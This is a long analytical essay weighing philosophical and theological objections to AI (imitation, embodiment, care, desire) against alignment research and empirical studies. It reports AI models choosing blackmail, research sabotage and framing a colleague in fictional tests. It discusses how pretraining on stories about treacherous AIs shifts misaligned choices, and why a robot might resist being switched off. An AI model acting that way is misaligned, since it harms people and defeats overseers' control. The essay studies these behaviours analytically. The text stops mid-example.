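*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that because people have goals, a model that imitates people imitates agents with goals, including goals that nobody mentioned in the prompt. The training text covers a huge range of personalities, and a particular context can call up one that deceives others or protects itself. Developers try to make sure the context calls up a benevolent character, but they can't anticipate every context.

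Modeling a goal isn't the same as having one, since a novelist can write a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. But a chatbot's predictions are also its actions. If a model predicts what a cornered employee would write in an email, and it has access to an email account, it may send that email to someone.

Bengio and his co-authors propose a system called "Scientist AI" that would explain what people write instead of continuing it. If its training text contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system would treat this as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence and estimate separately whether it is true. Telling an ordinary model to make only true statements is a weaker safeguard, because the model may imitate the many people in its training text who promise to tell the truth and then don't.

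### Do the faults survive further training?

Alignment researchers have measured how often models repeat popular misconceptions, a fault inherited from people. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type, which makes sense if they were better at predicting popular mistakes. This result is now historical, because those models had little of the post-training that chatbots receive today.

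More recent experiments are about conduct. The internet contains many stories about treacherous machines, along with technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text and then told it is an AI might predict that it will behave treacherously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same sort of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

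The models then answered 4,174 questions about situations such as designing their own successor. Each question had one aligned and one misaligned option. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. For each article question, thousands of the synthetic documents covered similar situations, but the textbook questions had no matching documents.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
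|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that bad examples made a model more inclined to misbehave. The drop to 9 per cent is much harder to explain by guessing and, unlike the rise, it carried over to the textbook questions.

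All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

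OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat this on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and gave a third neither set. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

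On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In ordinary chats, both copies trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the third, and the one with bad examples sometimes did best. On tests of the model as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks, the average differences were not significant. OpenAI used far less synthetic text than the original experiment, which might explain the weaker result. But Tice's group got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of training, so the amount of text probably isn't the whole explanation.

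AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually requires very prominent examples and little or no later training against the behaviour. The group publishes scenarios in which AI goes badly, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the OpenAI results mostly support it.

Stories affect a model more when they come late in its training, and they don't have to be about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for help. In 100 of the stories, the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model then had ordinary conversations with simulated users about topics such as medicine, money and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of the conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model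 trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the conversations with insults.

In another experiment, the human helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although no character had said they disliked spreadsheets. The model also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. It learned more from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from similar characters at less prestigious universities. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by removing stories about evil robots.

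The second claim is therefore true of a model just after pretraining, though later training can remove some of the faults. Alignment researchers discovered this independently. The claim follows from the training formula, and programmers had been saying "garbage in, garbage out" for decades. Researchers could have learned from Plato that a copyist reproduces errors, but not how much the last tenth of training matters or which characters a model will copy.

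### Learning virtue by imitation

Many philosophers and theologians have recommended imitation. In book III of the *Republic*, Plato himself wants his city's future guardians to imitate brave and self-controlled people from childhood, because imitation turns into habit. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things. Paul told the Christians in Corinth to imitate him as he imitated Christ, and *The Imitation of Christ* has been one of the most widely read Christian books since the fifteenth century. So a Christian critic of AI can't easily object to imitation as such, and has to ask whom the model imitates and how.

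Aristotle held that a person can do a just thing by luck or because somebody told them to. But to act as a just person does, he thought, they must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character.

Anthropic found a similar distinction while trying to correct Claude's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes fictional tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. After the team trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant discussing its values and why the action would be wrong, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

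Examples in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, and so was never tempted itself, worked even better. About 3 million tokens of them brought the rate down to around 1 per cent, which had taken about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples. The improvement depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

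Kutasov and colleagues also generated stories in which an AI behaves admirably, because they suspected that in unfamiliar situations Claude was falling back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Some described the AI's inner life, such as how it handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to other training documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large, carefully built set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

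This looks inconsistent with the OpenAI result, but the experiments differed. Anthropic's stories gave reasons and described a whole character, and its later reinforcement learning targeted harmful behaviour, while OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and similar reasoning tasks. OpenAI's model also did better on a blackmail test after training on text about well-behaved AIs, one of the few tests on which good examples clearly led to better results than bad ones. Anthropic's researchers don't know which feature of their stories mattered, and think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

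Someone who teaches ethics would probably have predicted that examples with reasons work better than examples alone. The Anthropic team may even have had help from someone with that background, since Amanda Askell is a co-author. But the reasons were also text for the model to imitate. They appeared in its explanations to users, and the experiments don't show that it acts because of them. Aristotle would not have called this virtue, but it is still useful to know that copying reasoned behaviour carried over to new situations better than copying behaviour alone.

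### Does it matter whether the model understands?

The claim that imitation is not understanding can be read as a prediction that a model will fail wherever it has nothing to copy. That prediction has done badly. Bengio and his co-authors explain why imitating people doesn't limit a model to human ability. A model learns from nearly everyone's writing at once, can search through possibilities much faster than a person, and can run as many copies that share what they find. Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. When they reward a model for answers that a program can check, it can learn solutions that nobody has written down.

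The claim can also mean that nothing is going on inside the system, however good its answers are. If two systems would write the same words and take the same actions in every situation, they are equally safe, even if only one of them understands what it is doing. So alignment researchers were right to set this version of the claim aside. It may still matter to someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot, or to a philosopher asking whether people owe a chatbot anything.

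A more useful version of the objection lies between these two. A student can memorise a code of ethics for an exam and ignore it at work, and a model might do the same. Anthropic's researchers had this worry about training Claude on documents about its constitution, so they were already testing the part of the objection that predicts behaviour. They compared how well differently trained models recalled facts about the constitution with how they behaved in the blackmail test. Models that knew it better also behaved better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully absorbed it.

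### Chatbots and the wish for company

The third claim is about what happens to people, so it could be true even if machines understood everything. It also long predates chatbots that could hold a good conversation. In *Alone Together* (2011), Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, argued that companionship from machines could lead people to expect less from each other.

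Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But relief straight after a conversation is weak evidence of how people will feel a month later, so longer trials are more informative.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam improved students' moods more than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that students who chatted with Sam lacked the chance to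 give something back. That explanation fits the theological belief that people are made for relationships, but the trial didn't find that the bot made anyone lonelier.

A much larger French trial did find harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to chatbots also spent less time with friends and family. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the bad results.

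However, the control group didn't do anything new. Thinking about your problems every day might make you lonelier even if you did it in a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone. A third group that wrote about the same personal subjects without a chatbot would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

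In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on social health. This doesn't contradict the French result, because a small trial can easily miss a small effect. With two equal groups and the usual statistical standards, a trial of 183 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, while a trial of 12,365 can detect differences of about 0.05. An effect of 0.1 would therefore probably show up in the French trial but not in the smaller one.

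Studies of heavy users are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks, with no group that went without a chatbot. People who chose to spend more time with it ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the time they spent was not assigned, and people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. The March 2025 paper also reported some differences between the assigned conditions, whereas the MIT Media Lab's abstract of the study reports no significant ones.

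Folk and Dunn's observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, they found evidence only for the reverse, that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

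None of this quite measures the wish for real relationships, which is what Leo worries about. The French participants spent more time alone and felt lonelier. People usually feel lonely when they have less company than they want, so this suggests that the participants still wanted other people. That wish might fade after years of chatbot use, but a 28-day trial is too short to show that.

The third claim therefore remains unsettled. There is fairly good evidence that daily personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier, but little evidence that they reduce the wish for company. Chatbot developers didn't ignore the subject either. Four OpenAI employees co-wrote the MIT study, which appeared more than a year before the encyclical.

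The French result gives developers a reason to change how they test their models. Participants enjoyed the conversations, but their lives got slightly worse. In preference learning, people compare answers within minutes, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably have scored those conversations well. To notice the harm, a developer would have to follow users for weeks. To test Leo's claim, the developer could also ask users at the beginning and end how much they want to see other people, then offer them a chance to do so and count how many turn up.

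## Did alignment research miss the objection that machines have no body?

Pope Leo also points out in his encyclical that AI has no body. Hubert Dreyfus had based a case against AI on that fact by 1972. AI researchers read him, ridiculed him and eventually tried to build some of what he described, which makes this the best-documented exchange between continental philosophy and AI.

Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI began at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of AI's founders, headed a new programme. Through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, Dreyfus was hired to evaluate the programme (Brey, 2001). He compared the field to alchemy.

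### Rules and relevance

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such predictions with the results and found that in several areas quick early success was followed by very little progress. For instance, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still couldn't choose the right word for a context. He also complained that moralists and theologians who criticized AI claimed that no machine could love or make moral choices, but never said what sort of machine they had in mind.

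His explanation starts with a chess player thinking aloud, who says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended and then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that programs could do it. He called noticing the rook "zeroing in". Newell, Simon and a colleague had themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player can't have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus thought that the rest of the board, at the edge of the player's attention, makes one area look promising.

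Everyday problems are harder still for a program, because any fact might matter. Someone betting on a horse would normally consider its age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such fact, and if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. A programmer could add a rule about which facts to check, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply that one. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have needs. They feel that something is unsatisfactory before they can say what, and the feeling guides them to what is relevant.

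### From relevance to the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus traced this sense of relevance to the body and argued that we usually perceive a whole before its parts. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, and like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you expect water and get a mouthful of milk, it tastes of neither at first.

Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty the idea that such expectations belong to the body. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly, and then at some point no longer needs them. Dreyfus denied that the driver is still running the same rules, only faster and unconsciously. Unlike a rule, which covers specified movements, a skill carries over to new ones, so someone who can recognise a rough surface by hand can also recognise it with a foot or by sight. Skilled people can also feel whether they are coping, so they don't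 check their success against a list. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) later used this account to argue that learning and skilled action need no mental representations.

Dreyfus then argued that all intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns, and that recognising patterns is a bodily skill, so an artificial intelligence would have to be an artificial agent with a body. He allowed that someone might build one from parts enough like ours, but he doubted that a digital computer could control it. To play ping-pong, for example, a computer would have to finish calculating the arm's movement before the ball arrived. He had heard that an elaborate arm with six degrees of freedom had sat at MIT for years because nobody had managed to program it to move.

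### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Dreyfus had already published the point about ping-pong in 1967, and it particularly annoyed Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that whether an arm can move fast enough to hit a ball is a routine engineering problem, and that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty could have no bearing on it. But he thought Merleau-Ponty might help people with the social and psychological problems robots would bring.

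Much of Papert's memo is abuse, but it contains some good objections. One is that how chess feels to a person doesn't tell an engineer how a machine must play it. Experience needn't reveal the mechanism behind it. When Papert looked at a clear blue sky, for example, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. He also thought the racing example held machines to a superhuman standard, since no human gambler considers every relevant fact.

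Papert's best objection was about quantity. Dreyfus had treated draughts as a game that a program could calculate and chess as one that it couldn't. Papert took 7 and 30 as plausible averages for the number of legal moves in a position. Looking six moves ahead then means considering

7⁶ = 117,649 sequences in draughts and 30⁶ = 729,000,000 in chess.

That is a huge difference, but a faster computer can make up for it. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

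In 1965 Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. He had a point, because the team started work on Mac Hack only in November 1966, as Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker report in *The Greenblatt Chess Program*. But he had also written that programs were probably near the limit of what they could do, and Papert asked how anyone could trust that judgement after it had failed so quickly.

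The game itself proved little. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon watched it and called it "a real cliffhanger" between two weak players.

Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and won mainly by counting out possible moves. AlphaGo Zero, a later program for the board game Go, was closer to Dreyfus's description of a human player. Wollowski (2024) notes in *Alchemy and AI* that it used pattern recognition to evaluate positions. Dreyfus had correctly identified something that early chess programs lacked, but he was wrong to think that no digital computer could have it.

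### Heideggerian AI

Attitudes at MIT softened, and in 1986 Dreyfus gave a talk there on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) reviews what researchers built from around that time on.

He judged these projects by whether they solved the frame problem. When something changes, a system has to work out which of its stored facts might now be wrong, without checking all of them. People in a classroom do this effortlessly. If the room gets too warm, they think of the windows and ignore the chalk dust, and they don't need to consider whether writing "open windows" on the blackboard has opened any.

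Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built mobile robots that kept no internal map and consulted their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He denied that Heidegger had influenced him, but said Dreyfus was right about the importance of the body. Dreyfus thought Brooks had made an important advance but avoided the frame problem, because his robots, like insects, responded to a few fixed features and never had to work out what had become relevant. Dreyfus made a similar criticism of Agre's program Pengi, whose designers had decided in advance everything that could matter in its game. Brooks then worked with the philosopher Daniel Dennett on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and handle objects. According to Dreyfus, Cog met none of its goals, and it went to a museum.

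Dreyfus had more hope for the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. When a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns of brain activity for all the other smells shifted too. Dreyfus took this as a sign of how past experience could change what stands out in the next situation. In ordinary computer memory, each item has its own address, and adding one doesn't change the others.

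But even a program based on Freeman's model would need to find the same things significant as we do. Dreyfus concluded that its makers would therefore have to include a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains. He thought there was no chance of this happening.

### How well has the argument held up?

Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based AI. Minsky had expected that a few million facts would be enough for common sense, but programs that relied on hand-written facts and rules remained brittle. By 2007 Dreyfus was saying that he had won, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*.

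Researchers got past the problem by having systems learn from examples, which didn't require bodies. Hubert Dreyfus knew about this approach. In an essay on the history of AI, he and his brother Stuart contrast a school that relied on logic and problem solving with one that relied on statistics and learning. Papert had co-written *Perceptrons* (1969), a well-known book about the limits of simple neural networks.

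Language models also have the property that Dreyfus admired in Freeman's rabbits: learning one thing can slightly change how they respond to everything else, because training adjusts numbers that the whole network shares. If you mention the goldenrod to a chatbot while discussing a race, it can explain why an allergy matters, even though nobody programmed a rule linking horses and pollen.

Models without bodies have become good at work that plainly takes intelligence. They finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI's gold-medal result at the finals of an international programming contest, its part in a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 2024 Wollowski judged that neural networks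 outperformed people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving, an exception that now looks out of date.

A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models get their common sense from writers who have bodies. That is probably true, but it changes the claim. If a system can learn what it needs from other people's descriptions of heat, hunger and heavy furniture, it doesn't need a body of its own.

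Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common-sense facts, had cited a human case against this objection. Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, was blind from birth and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently and had learned much from books read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that people could move around in the world. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, a largely sympathetic review of Dreyfus, put more weight on her belonging to a community of speakers. Language models fit Collins's view better, since they have no body but have vast contact with a community's language.

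Alignment researchers were right to set aside the claim that intelligence requires a body. They independently reached the sounder part of the objection, that people can't write down everything they know how to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that popularised preference learning, describes how researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A good backflip is hard to define in a formula, so they trained the robot using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips.

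### Seeing and moving

Dreyfus noticed in 1972 that computers did best at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, and worst at abilities we share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Something like this is still true. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects.

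That percentage comes from a test limited to questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and another AI model classified the causes of the errors. Also, 58 per cent of the questions included an image, so most errors would have involved images even if images caused no extra difficulty.

Two other results are stronger evidence that vision is a separate weakness. The models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, while people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Extra thinking time also helped the models much less with images. The researchers counted how often a model got four similar questions right on four tries each. Reducing reasoning effort in one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, lowered this score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by only 3 in vision.

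In *HumanSightBench* (2026), Su, Lin and colleagues report much lower scores. They kept only visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were already easy for models. GPT-6 Astra did best, but with three tries at each question it solved only 65.6 per cent overall and 27.5 per cent of the counting questions. The same model got 96.8 per cent on a single try in the test by Kelly and colleagues, so these scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers keep.

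About a sixth of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined involved something partly hidden, such as one key behind another on a ring. This fits the theory that models see badly because they have no bodies, since Dreyfus had argued that we see a house as having a back because we are used to walking round things. But models are improving quickly without bodies. On the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31 per cent in vision, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 per cent. Poor image processing or too few suitable training examples could explain the remaining errors just as well. A fairer test would train two models on the same number of images, let one of them choose its images by moving a camera or handling objects, and compare how well they count keys on a ring.

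Papert turned out to be right about ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a six-jointed robot arm on a moving base had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. The robot had learned its strokes by trial and error in simulation, which is close to Dreyfus's own account of how people acquire skills, in which you wave a hand about, happen to touch something you wanted to touch, and do that again. A table-tennis robot may still be unable to function in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would be a better test of the flexible coping Dreyfus had in mind.

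### Can something with nothing to lose care?

In his 2007 conclusion, Dreyfus also claims that things matter to us because we have needs, pleasures and pains. No test score can refute this claim. On this view, a being that can't suffer or die has no stake in anything, so it can't care about anything, including the people it is supposed to help.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, gave a biological version of this objection in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). An animal exists only as long as it keeps taking in matter and renewing itself, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. Jonas concluded that living things are concerned for their own existence and that a torpedo is not, however well it corrects its course towards a ship.

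*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies a similar argument to language models. A living cell makes its own parts, and nobody gave it the goal of continuing to do so. Even a bacterium swimming towards food acts on its own behalf, though it has no thoughts. An algorithm's goals come from the people who supply its instructions and data, so Jaeger says it has no agency of its own. He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, and infers that algorithms are extremely unlikely ever to be generally intelligent. He therefore wants people to discuss the dangers of today's narrow tools instead of worrying about artificial agents.

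This last step doesn't follow, because a system can be dangerous without being an agent in Jaeger's sense. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Jaeger could fairly say that its goals came from its training and the fictional scenario, but blackmail harms its victim wherever the goals came from. Claude could sabotage a research project even though it isn't an agent by his definition, while a bacterium, which is one, could not. Goal-directed behaviour in models doesn't refute what Jaeger says about agency, because he means something else by the word.

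Jaeger also says that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has explained why they may still be unsafe. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death.

The argument that only a vulnerable being can care conflicts with classical Christian doctrine, which holds that God cares for every creature and, in the divine nature, can't suffer or die. Theologians who accept this doctrine can't use that argument, though they may have other grounds for denying that a machine can care.

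As with understanding, it is often enough for safety that a system behaves reliably. A pacemaker keeps people alive without caring about them. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would have to keep their own vulnerable bodies in working order, partly so that things would matter to them. That could even make robots more dangerous, because they would have a reason of their own to resist being switched off. They also might not care about people, since many people who value their own lives care very little about anyone else's.

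Still, care leads people to do useful things that are hard to specify in instructions. For example, an elderly man might order no food for five days and then ask the AI assistant that manages his deliveries to cancel his newspaper. Someone who cared about him would probably call to check on him, even if nothing in the job description mentioned it. If the argument about care is right, a system with no needs of its own will overlook harms that nobody told it to watch for. This prediction connects the argument to Dreyfus's original one about relevance.

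Alignment researchers could test this prediction by hiding problems of this kind in hundreds of routine tasks, giving the tasks to both models and paid human assistants, and counting how often each group reports a problem. The benefits of training Claude on reasons are mildly encouraging, but the prediction is still open because Anthropic's tests presented obvious temptations rather than signs of trouble that are easy to miss. If the models noticed as many problems as the people did, a developer would have little practical reason to worry that the models don't care.

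## Did alignment research miss the objection about human desire?

Preference learning treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. Girard, Lacan and the Christian tradition of Augustine and Thomas Aquinas each have a theory of desire that makes this evidence harder to interpret. Their objections differ, and alignment researchers have addressed some much better than others.

### Girard, Lacan and Augustine on desire

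Girard developed his theory by reading novels. In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961), he discusses the opening of Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*, where the mayor of a small town decides to hire Julien Sorel to tutor his children. The mayor cares little about education. He wants Julien because he thinks a rival, Valenod, may want him. His desire grows when Julien's father hints at a better offer elsewhere.

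Girard thought that we want anything beyond our basic needs because a "model", a person we look up to, wants it or has it. A model who lives nearby easily becomes a rival, unlike the storybook knight Don Quixote copies. Douglas (2025), who teaches the history of philosophy at St Andrews, gives the example of an employee who copies her boss's clothes and speech and then aims for her job. The boss feels threatened and pushes back, which makes the job look more exclusive, so the employee wants it more. Girard also denied that people have original wants underneath the copied ones. He called the belief in a true self hidden inside us the "Romantic lie".

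Lacan separates need, demand and desire. A baby who cries for milk needs food, but the cry is also a demand for the mother's love, which milk can't satisfy. Lacan uses "desire" for what remains unsatisfied. It comes from a lack that no object fills, so it moves from one object to the next. The child also tries to work out what the mother wants and to be that for her, and Lacan concludes that a person's desire is always tied to the desire of others. On this account, giving people exactly what they asked for can leave the desire behind the request unsatisfied.

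In the *Confessions*, Augustine describes stealing pears as a boy, although he had better ones at home, and says that he would not have done it alone. Girard could have used the story, but Augustine worried more that his loves were in the wrong order, with lesser goods above greater ones. As a young man he prayed to be made chaste, "but not yet". Aquinas later distinguished a continent person, who feels strong bad desires and resists them, from a temperate person, whose desires have become reasonable through practice. Both would refuse a third glass of wine, so a record of their choices would not distinguish them.

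Girard disputes that a want belongs to one person, and Lacan disputes that meeting a want will satisfy the person who has it. Augustine and Aquinas hold that a person's wanting something is not by itself a good reason to supply it.

### What a preference score leaves out

Most of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues read use preferences in place of values. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a person picks option x over option y depends only on the gap between two fixed scores, s_x and s_y. The formula has no place for who is watching or what somebody else has just picked. To work backwards from choices to scores, take the share p of choices that went to x:

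s_x − s_y = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a person picks x 30 times in 100 when alone, and 70 times in 100 after seeing a rival pick it.

| Choices included | Share choosing x | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30% | −0.85 |
| After seeing a rival pick x | 70% | +0.85 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |

Someone who doesn't care which option they have would produce a difference of 0. This person cares in both situations, but what they want depends on whether the rival is present. The pooled figure also depends on how often the rival was present. If 80 per cent of the choices were made alone, x would get 38 per cent of all choices and the difference would be −0.49, even though the person hadn't changed.

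An engineer can fix this fairly easily by recording whether the rival had chosen x and, if so, adding 1.69 to the difference. The example is therefore a stronger objection to pooling data from different situations than to the mathematics.

The repair doesn't answer Girard's stronger claim. He would say that the person was copying somebody even when alone, perhaps an older sister or a character in a film. If so, −0.85 leaves out the rival's influence but still includes someone else's, and an engineer who treats it as what the person really wants is mistaken. Better data can reveal more of the influences on a choice, but they can't uncover a preference that had none.

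### Preferences as evidence

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who had argued with Rohin Shah in 2020 about the field's narrow range of philosophy, wrote a much fuller criticism with Carroll and two other co-authors in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They call the dominant approach "preferentist". It assumes that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that an aligned AI should do the same for them.

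The usual mathematical version is called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the chance of a choice c proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. With only two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. It allows for mistakes, but treats them as noise, so in the example above a model that ignored the rival would count the copying as random error.

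Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that most alignment methods assume preferences are "static" and "asocial". People change what they want by learning or reflecting, and sometimes on purpose, as when somebody practises an art form to appreciate it. Their wants also depend on other people's. Sometimes this is only for convenience, but a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants. A modeller can represent such links by letting one person's utility depend on another's, but the model still doesn't show whether the influence was good. A person may want something because of an oppressive custom.

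The co-authors answer that preferences are evidence about people's values and shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment. They argue that RLHF already treats preferences this way, despite how engineers describe it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes evaluators as choosing which of two outputs "they prefer". But developers usually ask them something more specific, such as which answer is more helpful or less harmful. An evaluator who would enjoy a cruel joke can still mark it down, because the question was about how an assistant should behave.

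The best reply to all three theories is that if preference data are only a practical signal of whether an answer meets a standard, the developer doesn't need a theory of desire, just as a driving examiner doesn't need to know why anyone wants to drive. This reply is even consistent with part of Lacan's theory. A paid evaluator is trying to work out what the company wants, so their choices were never a pure record of their own desires.

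The reply is weaker when developers train on ratings from ordinary users. A user who clicks thumbs-up probably means that they liked the answer, and they may have liked it for any of the reasons that worried Augustine. The reply also leaves open what a personal assistant should do when its user's wants change over the years, partly because of the assistant.

### Which version of a person should an AI serve?

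Micah Carroll, a co-author of that paper, had studied this last problem in more detail. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single fixed reward function with a separate one for each state of mind the person might be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and the first one scores −100 by his own lights. But it turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each new one at +100. If the system shows him one at each of ten steps, the total depends on which Bob does the judging:

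- Bob as he was at the start: 10 × (−100) = −1,000.
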